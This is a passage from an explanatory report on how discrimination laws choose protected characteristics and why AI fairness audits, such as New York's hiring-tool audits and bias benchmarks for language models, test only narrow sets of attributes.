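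Justice Gorsuch compared two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and otherwise alike. If the employer fires the man for this attraction and keeps the woman, his sex is one of the reasons he lost his job. Title VII forbids that, even if the employer's real objection is to gay people.

Justice Alito replied in dissent that an employer could refuse all gay applicants without ever learning any applicant's sex. Gorsuch answered that if an application form had a box for gay applicants to tick, nobody could explain who should tick it without mentioning men, women or sex. The dissenters had a better point about history. Hardly anyone in 1964 would have thought that the statute protected gay people, and Congress had considered bills to protect them for decades without passing one. Gorsuch held that the meaning of the statute's words mattered, regardless of what the people who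 voted for them expected.

The ruling in *Bostock* gave gay and transgender workers federal protection in every state, including about half the states that had no such law of their own. But the Court was interpreting only Title VII, a statute about employment. When it upheld Tennessee's ban on gender transition treatment for minors in *Skrmetti*, it declined to say whether the same reasoning applies outside Title VII.

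### Caste in Seattle, weight in New York

Cities sometimes protect a group before their state or country does. In February 2023 the city council of Seattle, where many South Asians work in technology, voted six to one to make it the first American city to ban caste discrimination. Supporters described Dalit workers who hid their surnames from higher-caste colleagues. The Hindu American Foundation objected that the law singled out South Asians and implied that they were especially likely to discriminate.

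California's legislature then passed a bill that would have listed caste as part of ancestry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2023, calling it unnecessary because the state already banned discrimination based on ancestry, religion and other traits that would cover caste.

Britain had a similar argument. In 2013 Parliament told ministers to make caste an aspect of race in the Equality Act. In 2018 the government decided not to, because a tribunal had suggested, in an employment case about an Indian domestic worker, Permila Tirkey, that "ethnic origins" could already include caste.

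Newsom and the British ministers may well be right about the law. The US Supreme Court's ruling that Arabs could sue over discrimination based on ancestry supports a broad reading. But a worker who relies on that reading has to win an argument about the word "ancestry" before a court will consider how her manager treated her. Employers are also less likely to train managers about a form of discrimination that the statute doesn't name.

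In 2023, New York City added height and weight to the characteristics its human rights law protects in jobs, housing and public places such as shops and restaurants. An employer may still consider weight if it prevents someone from doing the essential parts of the job. Michigan had banned weight discrimination at work 47 years earlier, but few other places had copied it.

### Grounds removed and narrowed

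In 2025 Iowa became the first American state to remove a protected group from its civil rights law. The legislature removed gender identity, which it had added in 2007. Governor Kim Reynolds said the old law had blurred the biological line between the sexes and had made taxpayers pay for gender surgery. Transgender Iowans can still sue an employer under *Bostock*. But the federal law on restaurants and hotels does not list sex, so *Bostock* does not help them if a restaurant refuses to serve them.

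Protection can also shrink while the wording of a list stays the same. In 2025, the UK Supreme Court reduced protection for some trans people by reading "sex" in the Equality Act as biological sex. In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in January 2025 to treat sex as fixed and biological. The EEOC soon asked courts to dismiss several lawsuits it had brought for transgender workers. Those workers can still sue for themselves because *Bostock* still binds the courts, but they have to find and pay a lawyer.

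How a ground got onto a list affects how easily someone can take it off. A new administration can change enforcement within weeks. Iowa's legislators needed an ordinary majority to remove a ground, while Malta's would need two-thirds to remove disability from the constitution. A court's interpretation lasts until the court reverses it or the legislature rewrites the statute.

### Do laws follow attitudes?

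One popular explanation for new protected grounds is that people come to disapprove of a form of discrimination, and the politicians they elect then ban it. Some of the largest datasets on American attitudes come from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests of bias. They state which of two groups they prefer, which measures explicit bias. The site also times them as they press keys to sort pictures and words. If they sort faster when pictures of thin people share a key with good words than when pictures of fat people do, they have an implicit bias towards thin people.

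Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026) analysed 9.5 million tests in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*. The middle columns of the table give the average answer to the direct question, on a scale from −3 to 3 where 0 means no preference.

| Preference | 2007 | 2024 | Change in explicit bias | Change in implicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over gay people | 0.61 | 0.08 | −86% | −61% |
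| White over Black people | 0.31 | −0.01 | −102% | −24% |
| Light over dark skin | 0.27 | 0.09 | −66% | −12% |
| Non-disabled over disabled people | 0.56 | 0.32 | −42% | +8% |
| Young over old people | 0.53 | 0.36 | −33% | +1% |
| Thin over fat people | 0.96 | 0.65 | −33% | +13% |

Implicit bias about sexual orientation fell steeply, while implicit bias about age and disability hardly changed and bias about weight grew. Explicit bias fell on every topic, including weight. Some volunteers may only have learned to hide their views, but even that would mean the norm had changed. Explicit bias also fell outside America. Kurdi, Charlesworth and Mair (2025) found in *International stability and change in explicit and implicit attitudes* that explicit bias about age, weight, sexuality, skin tone and race fell across 33 countries between 2009 and 2019.

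The decline in bias has since stopped in the United States. Charlesworth and Banaji's *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2022) reported that trends up to 2020 had mostly matched earlier forecasts. Between 2021 and 2024, however, bias rose on all six topics and against transgender people.

Some of the percentages make small changes look large. Explicit race bias rose by 79 per cent, but only from −0.04 to −0.01 on the seven-point scale, from a tiny preference for Black people to almost none. Explicit weight bias rose by 11 per cent, but that was a change of 0.07 points, more than twice as large. The sharpest political split was over transgender people. Conservatives' explicit preference for people who are not transgender rose by 31 per cent, while the same preference among liberals, already small, fell by about half.

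Two-thirds of the volunteers are women and about four-fifths have been to college, so they are not typical Americans. Charlesworth and colleagues weighted the answers to keep the mix of people constant from month to month, which makes the trends more trustworthy than the levels.

American law has not followed these attitudes closely. Congress protected older workers in 1967 and passed a broad law protecting disabled people in 1990, but decades later volunteers still showed a strong bias against both groups. Bias about sexual orientation fell faster than almost any other, but Congress never added sexual orientation to Title VII.

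This is partly because people can prefer one group without wanting the other mistreated. Someone can feel uneasy around disabled people and still think that an employer should build them a ramp. Polls about discrimination itself should be a fairer test, but the law lagged behind those too. In 1977 Gallup found that 56 per cent of Americans thought gay people should have equal job opportunities, 43 years before *Bostock*. In surveys from 2011 to 2013, Rebecca Puhl and colleagues found that about three-quarters of Americans favoured a ban on weight discrimination at work, which most states still lack. Public support probably makes it easier to add a protected characteristic, but it is a poor predictor of when that will happen.

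### After the marriage ruling

Law may also change norms. In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the country, and psychologists had prepared to measure the effect. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July. Right after the ruling, people's estimates of how many other Americans supported same-sex marriage jumped, and the increase lasted for weeks. But their own opinions did not change, according to *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017). The jump in perceived support was twice as large as the growth in actual support over the previous 15 years, Paluck's group later wrote in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*

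The survey alone can't show that the ruling caused the jump, because something else that week might have caused it. So before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck had also run an experiment with 1,673 people, telling some that experts expected the Court to approve same-sex marriage and others the opposite. Those told to expect approval gave higher estimates of public support, as Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) explains. In this experiment, people's own attitudes also became more favourable, which makes it harder to say that rulings don't change personal opinions.

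Perceived norms matter because people often behave as they think others expect. A landlord who dislikes gay couples may rent to them anyway if he believes his neighbours would disapprove of him refusing.

People may have been responding to the wedding photographs, the parades and the White House lit in rainbow colours rather than to the judges. Paluck's group was able to separate the effect of a ruling from the effect of the public reaction in May 2022, when someone leaked a draft ruling that would end the constitutional right to abortion. The group was already tracking 3,000 people, and their estimates of public support for legal abortion rose, even though the ruling went the other way. The change was about half the size of the one in 2015. People seem to have learned more about public opinion from the protests than from the Court.

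Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues studied a longer period, using about a million Project Implicit tests taken over 12 years. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, beginning with Massachusetts in 2004, so the researchers could compare anti-gay bias before and after each state's decision. In states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves, bias had been steady or falling before the change and then fell about twice as fast, according to McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019).

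The Supreme Court imposed same-sex marriage on fifteen states that had not legalised it themselves. Anti-gay bias in those states rose immediately after the ruling. Hehman suggests that support there was still too low for most people to accept the change.

The staggered dates rule out a single national event as the cause, but states did not choose their dates at random. States where opinion was about to improve quickly were also more likely to pass a marriage law, which would make the law appear to have caused the improvement. Hehman accepts that laws and opinion could each affect the other. The two studies are compatible because opinions that don't change over five months can change over several years, and a national average can hide a rise in some states and a fall in others.

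Both studies are about marriage, which leads to weddings and front-page news coverage. Guernsey's age law will lead to neither, so there is little reason to expect a similar shift in what islanders think their neighbours believe about older workers.

### Why some groups wait longer

A group with an organised campaign has an advantage in getting onto the list. Koefoed's *Coalition calls on WA MPs to back Equal Opportunity Bill* (2026) reports that unions in Western Australia joined women's services and Aboriginal, disability and LGBTIQA+ organisations to press MPs to pass the bill. In OUTinPerth's *Equal Opportunity* (2026), campaign member Misty Farquhar describes years of lobbying and the compromises involved. Farquhar says that some gaps in the bill reflect what the government thinks the upper house will accept, and that federal law limits how far the state can go on religious exemptions.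 Homeless people would have struggled to win a place in such a bill alone, since few of them have the time or money to lobby.

Campaigners also need numbers, and governments rarely collect them for a trait that isn't yet on a list. In the American debate over caste, for example, two-thirds of Dalits surveyed by Equality Labs, a Dalit rights group, said they had been treated unfairly at work. But the group recruited volunteers, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. A 2020 survey for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, sampled Indian Americans more carefully, and only 5 per cent reported caste discrimination. It included very few Dalits, though, so it is weak evidence of how often they face discrimination. Seattle's council acted largely on testimony instead.

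Cost explains some of the longest delays. Guernsey has put off requiring equal pay for work of equal value for several years because it would cost millions of pounds, according to Guernsey Press. Germany long resisted a 2008 European proposal to extend protection against discrimination by age, disability, religion and sexual orientation from work to shops and housing, partly because of the burden on business. The proposal needed every member state's agreement and still had not passed 17 years later. In New York, a business group complained that nobody had properly considered the cost of the weight law. Legislators often respond to such objections by writing exceptions. Guernsey expects a broad range of them in its age law, so that special arrangements for children and the elderly can continue.

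Some politicians also worry that one new ground will lead to another. In 2023 the British government refused even to consult on making menopause a protected characteristic. It said women could already rely on sex, age and disability, and that a new ground might have unintended consequences, such as discrimination against men with long-term medical conditions. The first argument has some force, but a woman whose symptoms are not severe enough to count as a disability may struggle to rely on that ground. The second is weaker, because the Act already protects pregnancy without harming men who are ill.

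### Political opinion in Belfast and poverty in France

Lists also differ because countries have had different conflicts. In Northern Ireland, discrimination against Catholics was one of the grievances behind the civil rights marches of the late 1960s. In the 1971 census, Catholic men were more than two and a half times as likely to be unemployed as Protestant men. Since 1976, employers there have been legally barred from discriminating by religious belief or political opinion. The two grounds belong together because most Catholics were nationalists and most Protestants were unionists, so an employer could have turned away Catholics by asking how they voted.

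Because of the same conflict, the law does not protect opinions that support the use of violence for political ends in Northern Ireland. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled against two former republican prisoners whom a homelessness charity had refused to employ, although both said they no longer supported violence.

The rest of the United Kingdom has never listed political opinion in the same way. In 2004 a company in Bradford dismissed a bus driver, Arthur Redfearn, after voters elected him as a councillor for the far-right British National Party. He had not worked there long enough to claim unfair dismissal. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 that British law should have given him some way to challenge the decision. Parliament responded by removing the minimum period of service in such cases, but it did not add political opinion to the Equality Act's list.

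France has one of the longest lists in Europe, with more than 20 grounds. In 2016 it added particular vulnerability due to a person's economic situation, if the discriminator can see or knows about that vulnerability. ATD Quart Monde, an anti-poverty organisation, had campaigned for the change for years, using accounts of poor people whom landlords, doctors and a museum had turned away. A landlord may still check that a tenant can afford the rent.

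Two years earlier France had added place of residence, after complaints that employers rejected applicants from the poor suburbs around Paris and other cities. Many people in these suburbs come from immigrant families. French law tightly restricts statistics on ethnic origin, so researchers and courts can check for discrimination by address more easily than for discrimination by origin. The list also includes physical appearance, so a worker in France, like one in New York, can challenge a rejection for being fat.

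A long list does not guarantee strong enforcement. Employers in Northern Ireland with more than ten workers must report how many are Protestant and how many are Catholic, and if a worker won't answer, the employer can infer it from facts such as which school she attended. A Catholic in Belfast who suspects bias can therefore often compare her employer's figures with the local workforce. The Catholic share of the monitored workforce rose from about 35 per cent in 1990 to about half by 2020, partly because the population changed. Nobody collects similar figures on political opinion. French employers don't record which applicants looked poor, and a poor tenant in Lyon who suspects bias usually has only her own case as evidence.

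## What goes wrong when an audit copies the legal list?

An auditor who has to choose attributes quickly can copy them from the local discrimination statute, which is a reasonable start because people can sue over those traits. But hardly anyone tests the whole list. Researchers and auditors mostly examine sex, race and sometimes age, because their data already contain them.

*Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 164 papers on fairness in software that learns from data. By its count, age, race, gender and country accounted for 79.5 per cent of the work, and the first three for about 72.5 per cent. (A summary line in the survey leaves out country but still says four in five, which is slightly too high.) Within software engineering, 24 publications examined gender, 21 race and 15 age, but only two examined religion, and the survey's table has no entry for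 disability. Soremekun and colleagues put this down to convenience. Changing a speaker's accent in a recording is much harder than changing "male" to "female" in a spreadsheet.

### Protected by eight legal sources, missing from the data

Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, collected the grounds named in six human rights documents from around the world, in American lending law and in European hiring law. They then compared these lists with 36 datasets that researchers had used in 142 papers.

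All eight legal sources protect religion, but none of the 36 datasets recorded it. Five of the eight name disability. Three datasets included information on disability or health, but nobody had used it to test for unfairness. Age appears in only four of the legal sources, yet it is one of the most studied attributes. Researchers therefore seem to be copying only the part of the legal list that existing datasets already record.

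Privacy law explains some of the gaps, since European rules restrict data on religion and health, and American rules restrict what employers may ask about disability. It doesn't explain why researchers also neglect wealth and social class, which the datasets record more often. In the most popular dataset, income is what the model predicts, so researchers treat a low income as the correct prediction for some people rather than as a possible ground of unfair treatment.

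Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, reviewed 95 studies and found the same three datasets over and over:

| Dataset | What it contains | Attributes usually tested | Studies using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | American census records from 1994 | Sex, race | 48 |
| German Credit | 1,000 bank customers in 1970s West Germany | Age, sex | 37 |
| COMPAS | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013–14 | Race, sex | 30 |

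Even these columns are less reliable than they look. Ten of the 22 papers on German Credit in Simson and colleagues' sample reported using the customers' sex, which can't be recovered from the dataset. COMPAS sorts defendants into six racial groups. Leaving aside how anyone decided who belonged to which group, 53 of the 59 papers that explained how they used the groups reduced them to two. Only one paper kept all six. The other 58 either deleted the Asian and Native American defendants or merged them into a larger group.

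Papers from 2026 still rely on these datasets. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) runs six tests, all on sex, race or age, using Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses all three of the older datasets alongside newer census data. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tests a tool for auditing recruitment software on Adult and COMPAS, neither of which contains job applications. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) draws partly on one alternative, FairGround, a larger collection that Simson and others built to move beyond the usual few.

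Researchers have good reason to reuse old data, because two methods are easier to compare when both have run on the same records. That is reason enough for a paper about mathematics, but it doesn't justify a company using such papers to decide which columns to check.

### New York's hiring audits

An audit that leaves out an attribute can miss a large gap. Suppose a tool screens 500 applicants under 40 and 500 over 40, with equal numbers of men and women in each age group. It advances half of the younger applicants and 30 per cent of the older ones, regardless of sex. Men and women both advance at a rate of 40 per cent, so the impact ratio is 1.00 for sex but 0.60 for age.

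New York City's Local Law 144 would not require anyone to calculate the second figure. Since July 2023, the law has barred employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two together. The city took these categories from the EEO-1, the federal staffing form. The city's human rights law protects many more characteristics, including age, disability and now weight.

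*Null Compliance* (2024) calls the audited categories "a narrow set". In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found 116 audits that companies had published by November 2024. Nearly all covered only what the law required, leaving out age, disability and pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research by Lara Groves and colleagues, which found that industry lobbying helped keep those characteristics out of the law.

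The audits also have problems with sex and race. In 83 per cent of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 90 of 200 white applicants and 80 of 200 Black applicants advance, a ratio of 0.89, and another 100 applicants left the race question blank. If all 100 were Black and none advanced, the true Black rate would be 80 of 300 and the ratio would be 0.59. If all 100 advanced instead, the ratio would be 1.33. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, which they acknowledge is a worst case. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

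The law also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, so audits often include no ratio for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants. Where an employer has too little real data, the auditor may use test data instead. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results contain no information about the tool.

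### What the state found when it checked the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of its work in December 2025. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints.

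His staff rechecked 32 companies. They found 17 possible violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department struggled most when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit, according to a release reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This problem is hard to fix because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. A company with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, or it may have concluded that the law doesn't apply to it.

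The law was still in force in August 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), and the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Employers who ignore the law risk penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but they will cover only sex and race.

Since January 2026, the Illinois human rights act has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in employment, and the prohibition covers more than the two characteristics that New York audits. The act doesn't require anyone to publish figures, though, so an applicant still has to suspect discrimination before she can complain of it.

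### Derek Mobley's applications

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, and got none of them. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had rejected him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). An audit that met New York's requirements would have covered race but not age or disability.

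The age claim has grown more than any other part of the case. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss claims against the company. The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability.

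On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse those classes and to break up the age collective. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says that the case lumps together three features that were trained on different data and that each customer switches on and configures for itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the collective. The hearing on the collective is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

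The case is good evidence that the characteristics an audit law names can be quite different from the ones people sue over. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates against anybody, so the case isn't evidence that it does. Workday's point about configuration also matters for auditors, because if each employer sets up the tool differently, an audit that pools many employers' data could find no problem even though one employer's version rejects nearly everyone over 50.

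An auditor could have tested for age fairly easily, because a graduation date usually gives a rough idea of it. Disability is much harder to test for, because few applicants mention it and those who do may not be typical of disabled applicants.

### Taking an American list to India

American law does at least recognise the characteristics missing in New York. An auditor who checks only sex and race in India will miss caste, even though the Indian constitution lists it next to them.

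Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues made this argument at length in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), based on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and others who work on discrimination in India. They wrote that Indian systems could do harm along lines of caste, religion, class, ethnicity, gender, disability and sexual orientation.

They also doubted that replacing "race" with "caste" would be enough. Many fairness methods assume that a dataset covers most people and that each record belongs to one person. But in India, poorer and rural people, especially women, were much less likely to be online, and members of a household often shared a phone. Some interviewees described safety apps in which middle-class users tended to mark Dalit and Muslim neighbourhoods as dangerous, which could lead to more policing there. Even with accurate caste data, an auditor would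 still have to notice that people in those neighbourhoods had written few of the ratings.

Language models may show caste bias because they learn from text in which people express it. Khyati Khandelwal and colleagues at Oxford wrote fill-in-the-blank sentences in which one answer fits a stereotype. For example, a model might have to choose between "Brahmin" and "Dalit" in a sentence about a learned man or a sewage cleaner. Most of the models they first tested, in 2023, were strongly biased towards Indian stereotypes, more so than towards Western ones about race and gender.

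In 2025 MIT Technology Review gave 105 of these sentences to GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, and it chose the stereotyped answer in 80 (76 per cent). The older GPT-4o had refused to complete 42 per cent of the sentences, while GPT-5 almost never refused. A test of race and gender would not have shown that the newer model was worse on these sentences.

Filling in blanks is a crude measure. Most sewage cleaners in India are Dalits, so a model that completes the sentence that way may reflect that fact, and it won't necessarily mark down a Dalit's job application. Other researchers have used more realistic tasks. Preetam Dammu and colleagues at the University of Washington (2024) had eight models write 1,920 conversations in which co-workers discussed a job applicant. They found harmful content in 69 per cent of the conversations about caste, compared with 48 per cent of all the conversations,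 some of which were about race. OpenAI's models did much better than the open models.

Janki Nawale and colleagues built a larger test, *FairI Tales* (2025), with 20,000 scenarios covering 85 Indian castes, religions, regions and tribes. They ran it on 14 models and found strong bias against marginalised groups, which persisted when they asked the models to explain their decisions. Agrima Seth and colleagues studied whether a model leaves groups out. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in India, then compared the characters with the census. Hindus and higher castes appeared far more often than their share of the population, even when the prompt encouraged variety.

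These tests differ too much for anyone to average their results, and developers have since replaced most of the models. But all the tests found caste bias of some kind, and several found it in models whose developers had already worked on race and gender. Those developers had probably reduced the biases they were measuring.

### A bias test in Korean

Many developers measure bias with BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. In one question, a man and his grandson are outside a shop trying to book a cab by phone, and the model has to identify which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. In a second version, the text gives the answer, and the tester checks whether the model still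 gets it right when the answer contradicts the stereotype.

The questions cover nine characteristics that matter in the United States, such as race, religion and disability, but not caste. Translating the questions doesn't change which groups they cover, so researchers elsewhere have had to rebuild the test.

Jiho Jin and colleagues did this for South Korea in *KoBBQ* (2024). They sorted the American questions into three piles. Some worked in Korea with little more than a translation. In others the stereotype was familiar but Koreans attached it to different people, so the researchers changed the group. They threw out the rest because Koreans don't hold the stereotype. They then added four characteristics that the American test lacked:

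- the part of the country a person comes from
- family structure
- political orientation
- educational background

KoBBQ, a Korean version of the BBQ bias benchmark, used a survey of Koreans to check that its stereotypes were real. It has 268 templates and about 76,000 questions. The same models got different bias scores on KoBBQ than on a machine translation of BBQ, so a Korean developer who had only translated BBQ would have measured the wrong thing, even if the score looked precise.

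India needed different changes, so Aditya Tomar and colleagues' *BharatBBQ* (2025) includes caste and region. It has 49,108 questions in each of eight languages, and bias was often stronger in Indian languages than in English. A company that adds caste to its list but tests its model only in English could therefore still miss much of the bias.

A local test can also be too narrow. The Korean researchers chose four new characteristics, and a migrant worker or a North Korean defector might have chosen others. Still, their method is easy to copy. They started with a borrowed list and asked local people whether each item described anything they recognised.

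### Who does the software think is privileged?

An auditor can choose the right characteristic and still look for harm to only one of the groups it defines. This mistake is easy to make because some fairness software requires the user to decide beforehand which group is better off.

AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit that IBM released in 2018, is a popular example. Many of its measures require the user to name a "privileged" and an "unprivileged" group. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) describes this division as standard and links protected attributes to "societal bias or historical injustice". The user therefore writes a judgment about history into the code. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) adds that the toolkit's methods for reducing bias are built for attributes with two groups, so someone also has to reduce race to two categories.

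*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the toolkit comes with ready-made versions of the common datasets, with the privileged groups already labelled. In Adult, the default privileged groups are men and white people. In COMPAS, they are white people and women, because women are less likely to be rearrested. So even in the defaults, neither sex is privileged in every decision.

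The toolkit's version of the impact ratio always divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's:

Ratio = unprivileged group's selection rate ÷ privileged group's selection rate

Suppose a tool advances 57 per cent of women and 43 per cent of men, and the auditor has labelled men as privileged. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.57 ÷ 0.43 = 1.33. An auditor who only checks whether the ratio is below 0.80 will pass the tool. If she divides by the higher rate, as American regulators do, she gets 0.75, which is below the limit. IBM's own demonstration treats ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, which would also catch this case, so the fault lies partly with users who remember only the lower limit.

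Legal protection can also lead someone to mislabel a group. Barach says that the privileged group is whichever one gets the good outcome more often in the data. He reports those rates for sex and race, and they fit his labels. He gives no rates for age, and treats people over 40 as the disadvantaged group because American law protects them. But in the Adult data the good outcome is an income above $50,000, and people over 40 reach it more often than younger people do, so by his own rule they should be the privileged group.

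### Résumés with the names changed

Researchers can test which way a model is biased by giving it the same résumé under different names. In several recent experiments, models favoured women and non-white applicants, so employers' old habits are not a reliable guide to a model's bias.

David Rozado (2025) asked 22 language models to choose between two candidates for jobs in 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He then swapped the names between the résumés and asked again. Across 30,800 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time, and all 22 favoured women. That gives men an impact ratio of 0.76. The models also strongly preferred whichever candidate came first in the prompt, a bias unrelated to any protected characteristic.

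Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that several leading models showed little bias when the prompt was simple. When a more realistic prompt included a real company's description of itself and told the models to be selective, they favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Instructions to avoid discrimination worked with the simple prompt but did not reliably work with the realistic one.

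Other experiments had the opposite result. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. The models favoured white-sounding names in 85 per cent of comparisons and women's names in only 11 per cent. Sugat and Rochana Chaturvedi (2025) asked mid-sized open models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for each of 332,044 real job adverts. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs, but women's share of the choices ranged from about 1 per cent in one model to about 87 per cent in another.

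Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) gave five models about 361,000 invented résumés. The models scored women higher than men, but scored Black men lower than equally qualified white men. An auditor who checked only sex or only race would have seen only part of this pattern, a problem that audits of combined groups deal with.

The models that rank by similarity probably had less training against giving offence than the chatbots, which might explain some of the disagreement, but none of these studies tests this. All of them use invented applicants, so they can't show how many real people lost a job. They do show fairly convincingly that an auditor can't predict the direction of bias from history, since it depends on the model, the prompt and the job.

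The New York audits suggest the same with real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues looked at the sets of results in which some group's rate fell below four-fifths of another's. In 41 per cent, a non-white group was behind white applicants. In the other 59 per cent, there was no clear pattern in which group did best or which did badly.

### Amsterdam corrects its model

Bias can also change direction after someone tries to remove it. Amsterdam wanted software to help decide which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud, and the city tried harder than most to make it fair. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw got access to the project and reported on it in 2025.

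The city trained a model called Smart Check on about 3,400 earlier investigations. The model's 15 inputs excluded the most sensitive facts about applicants, such as nationality. The first version still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, presumably because some of the inputs were correlated with nationality.

City staff responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. A common version of the method gives each case this weight:

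Weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) ÷ share of cases with both

In an invented set of 1,000 investigations, 400 are of migrants and 600 are of Dutch nationals, and staff found a problem with 200 people from each group. A migrant with a problem gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 0.8. A Dutch national with a problem gets 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 1.2. After reweighting, problems are equally common in both groups in the training data, so the model is less likely to treat traits associated with being a migrant as signs of a problem.

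In Amsterdam the reweighted model looked much fairer on the old data. But when the city tried it on about 1,600 new applications, the groups it wrongly flagged more often were now Dutch nationals and women. It also did no better than human caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city ended the project in late 2023.

It isn't clear why the bias changed direction. The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants, who may have differed from the people staff had chosen to investigate in the past. The pilot was also small, and only some of the 1,600 were wrongly flagged, so chance could explain part of the change. The city learned of the change only because it compared the groups again instead of checking only for bias against migrants, which had gone.

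### Testing in both directions

A one-sided test checks for a difference in one direction, and a two-sided test checks for a difference in either direction. If 114 of 200 women and 86 of 200 men advance, the gap is 14 percentage points. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 5 points if the tool treated the sexes alike, so this gap is 2.8 times the usual size.

A one-sided test for bias against women gives a p-value of 0.997, the probability of a result at least this unfavourable to women if there were no bias. The auditor would therefore report that she had found nothing. A two-sided test gives 0.005, which means a gap this wide in either direction would arise by chance about once in 200 audits, so she would have to investigate it.

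The two-sided test needs about 27 per cent more applicants than a one-sided test for a gap in the right direction to have the same chance of detecting a real gap at the usual threshold. That could matter for a small minority group, but a large employer can easily meet the requirement.

A stronger objection is that the two-sided test ignores the history that put sex on the legal list, because it treats a gap against men like a gap against women. That history is a good reason to fix a tool that holds back women first, since on Khaitan's view the tool adds to a disadvantage they already have in many parts of life. But it isn't a reason to avoid checking for gaps against men, who can sue under Title VII on the same terms.

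US federal age discrimination law protects only people aged 40 and over, so an auditor who only wants to know whether an employer has broken it can run a one-sided test for bias against that group. This test would not detect a hiring tool that rejects capable 25-year-olds. The employer would probably still want to know about that, even though it breaks no federal law.

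## Can an audit find harmed groups that the law does not name?

An auditor who tests every characteristic on the legal list for bias in either direction can still miss harmed groups. A hiring tool might select women and men at similar rates, and Black and white applicants at similar rates, yet reject nearly every Black woman. An insurer's program might charge people more because of their flat number, which no statute mentions. Auditors can look for both problems, but they often have data on too few people to be sure of what they find. Lawyers also disagree about whether charging people more because of their flat number can count as discrimination.

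### Black women at General Motors

General Motors hired no Black women before 1964. During a recession in the 1970s, the company laid people off by seniority, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. Five Black women sued, arguing that the seniority system prolonged the earlier discrimination.

In 1976 a federal court in Missouri refused to treat a suit against General Motors as a case about Black women. As Crenshaw (1989) recounts in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the court would consider race or sex, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim because General Motors had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. The court worried about giving them a "super-remedy" and about new protected groups multiplying by "permutation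 and combination".

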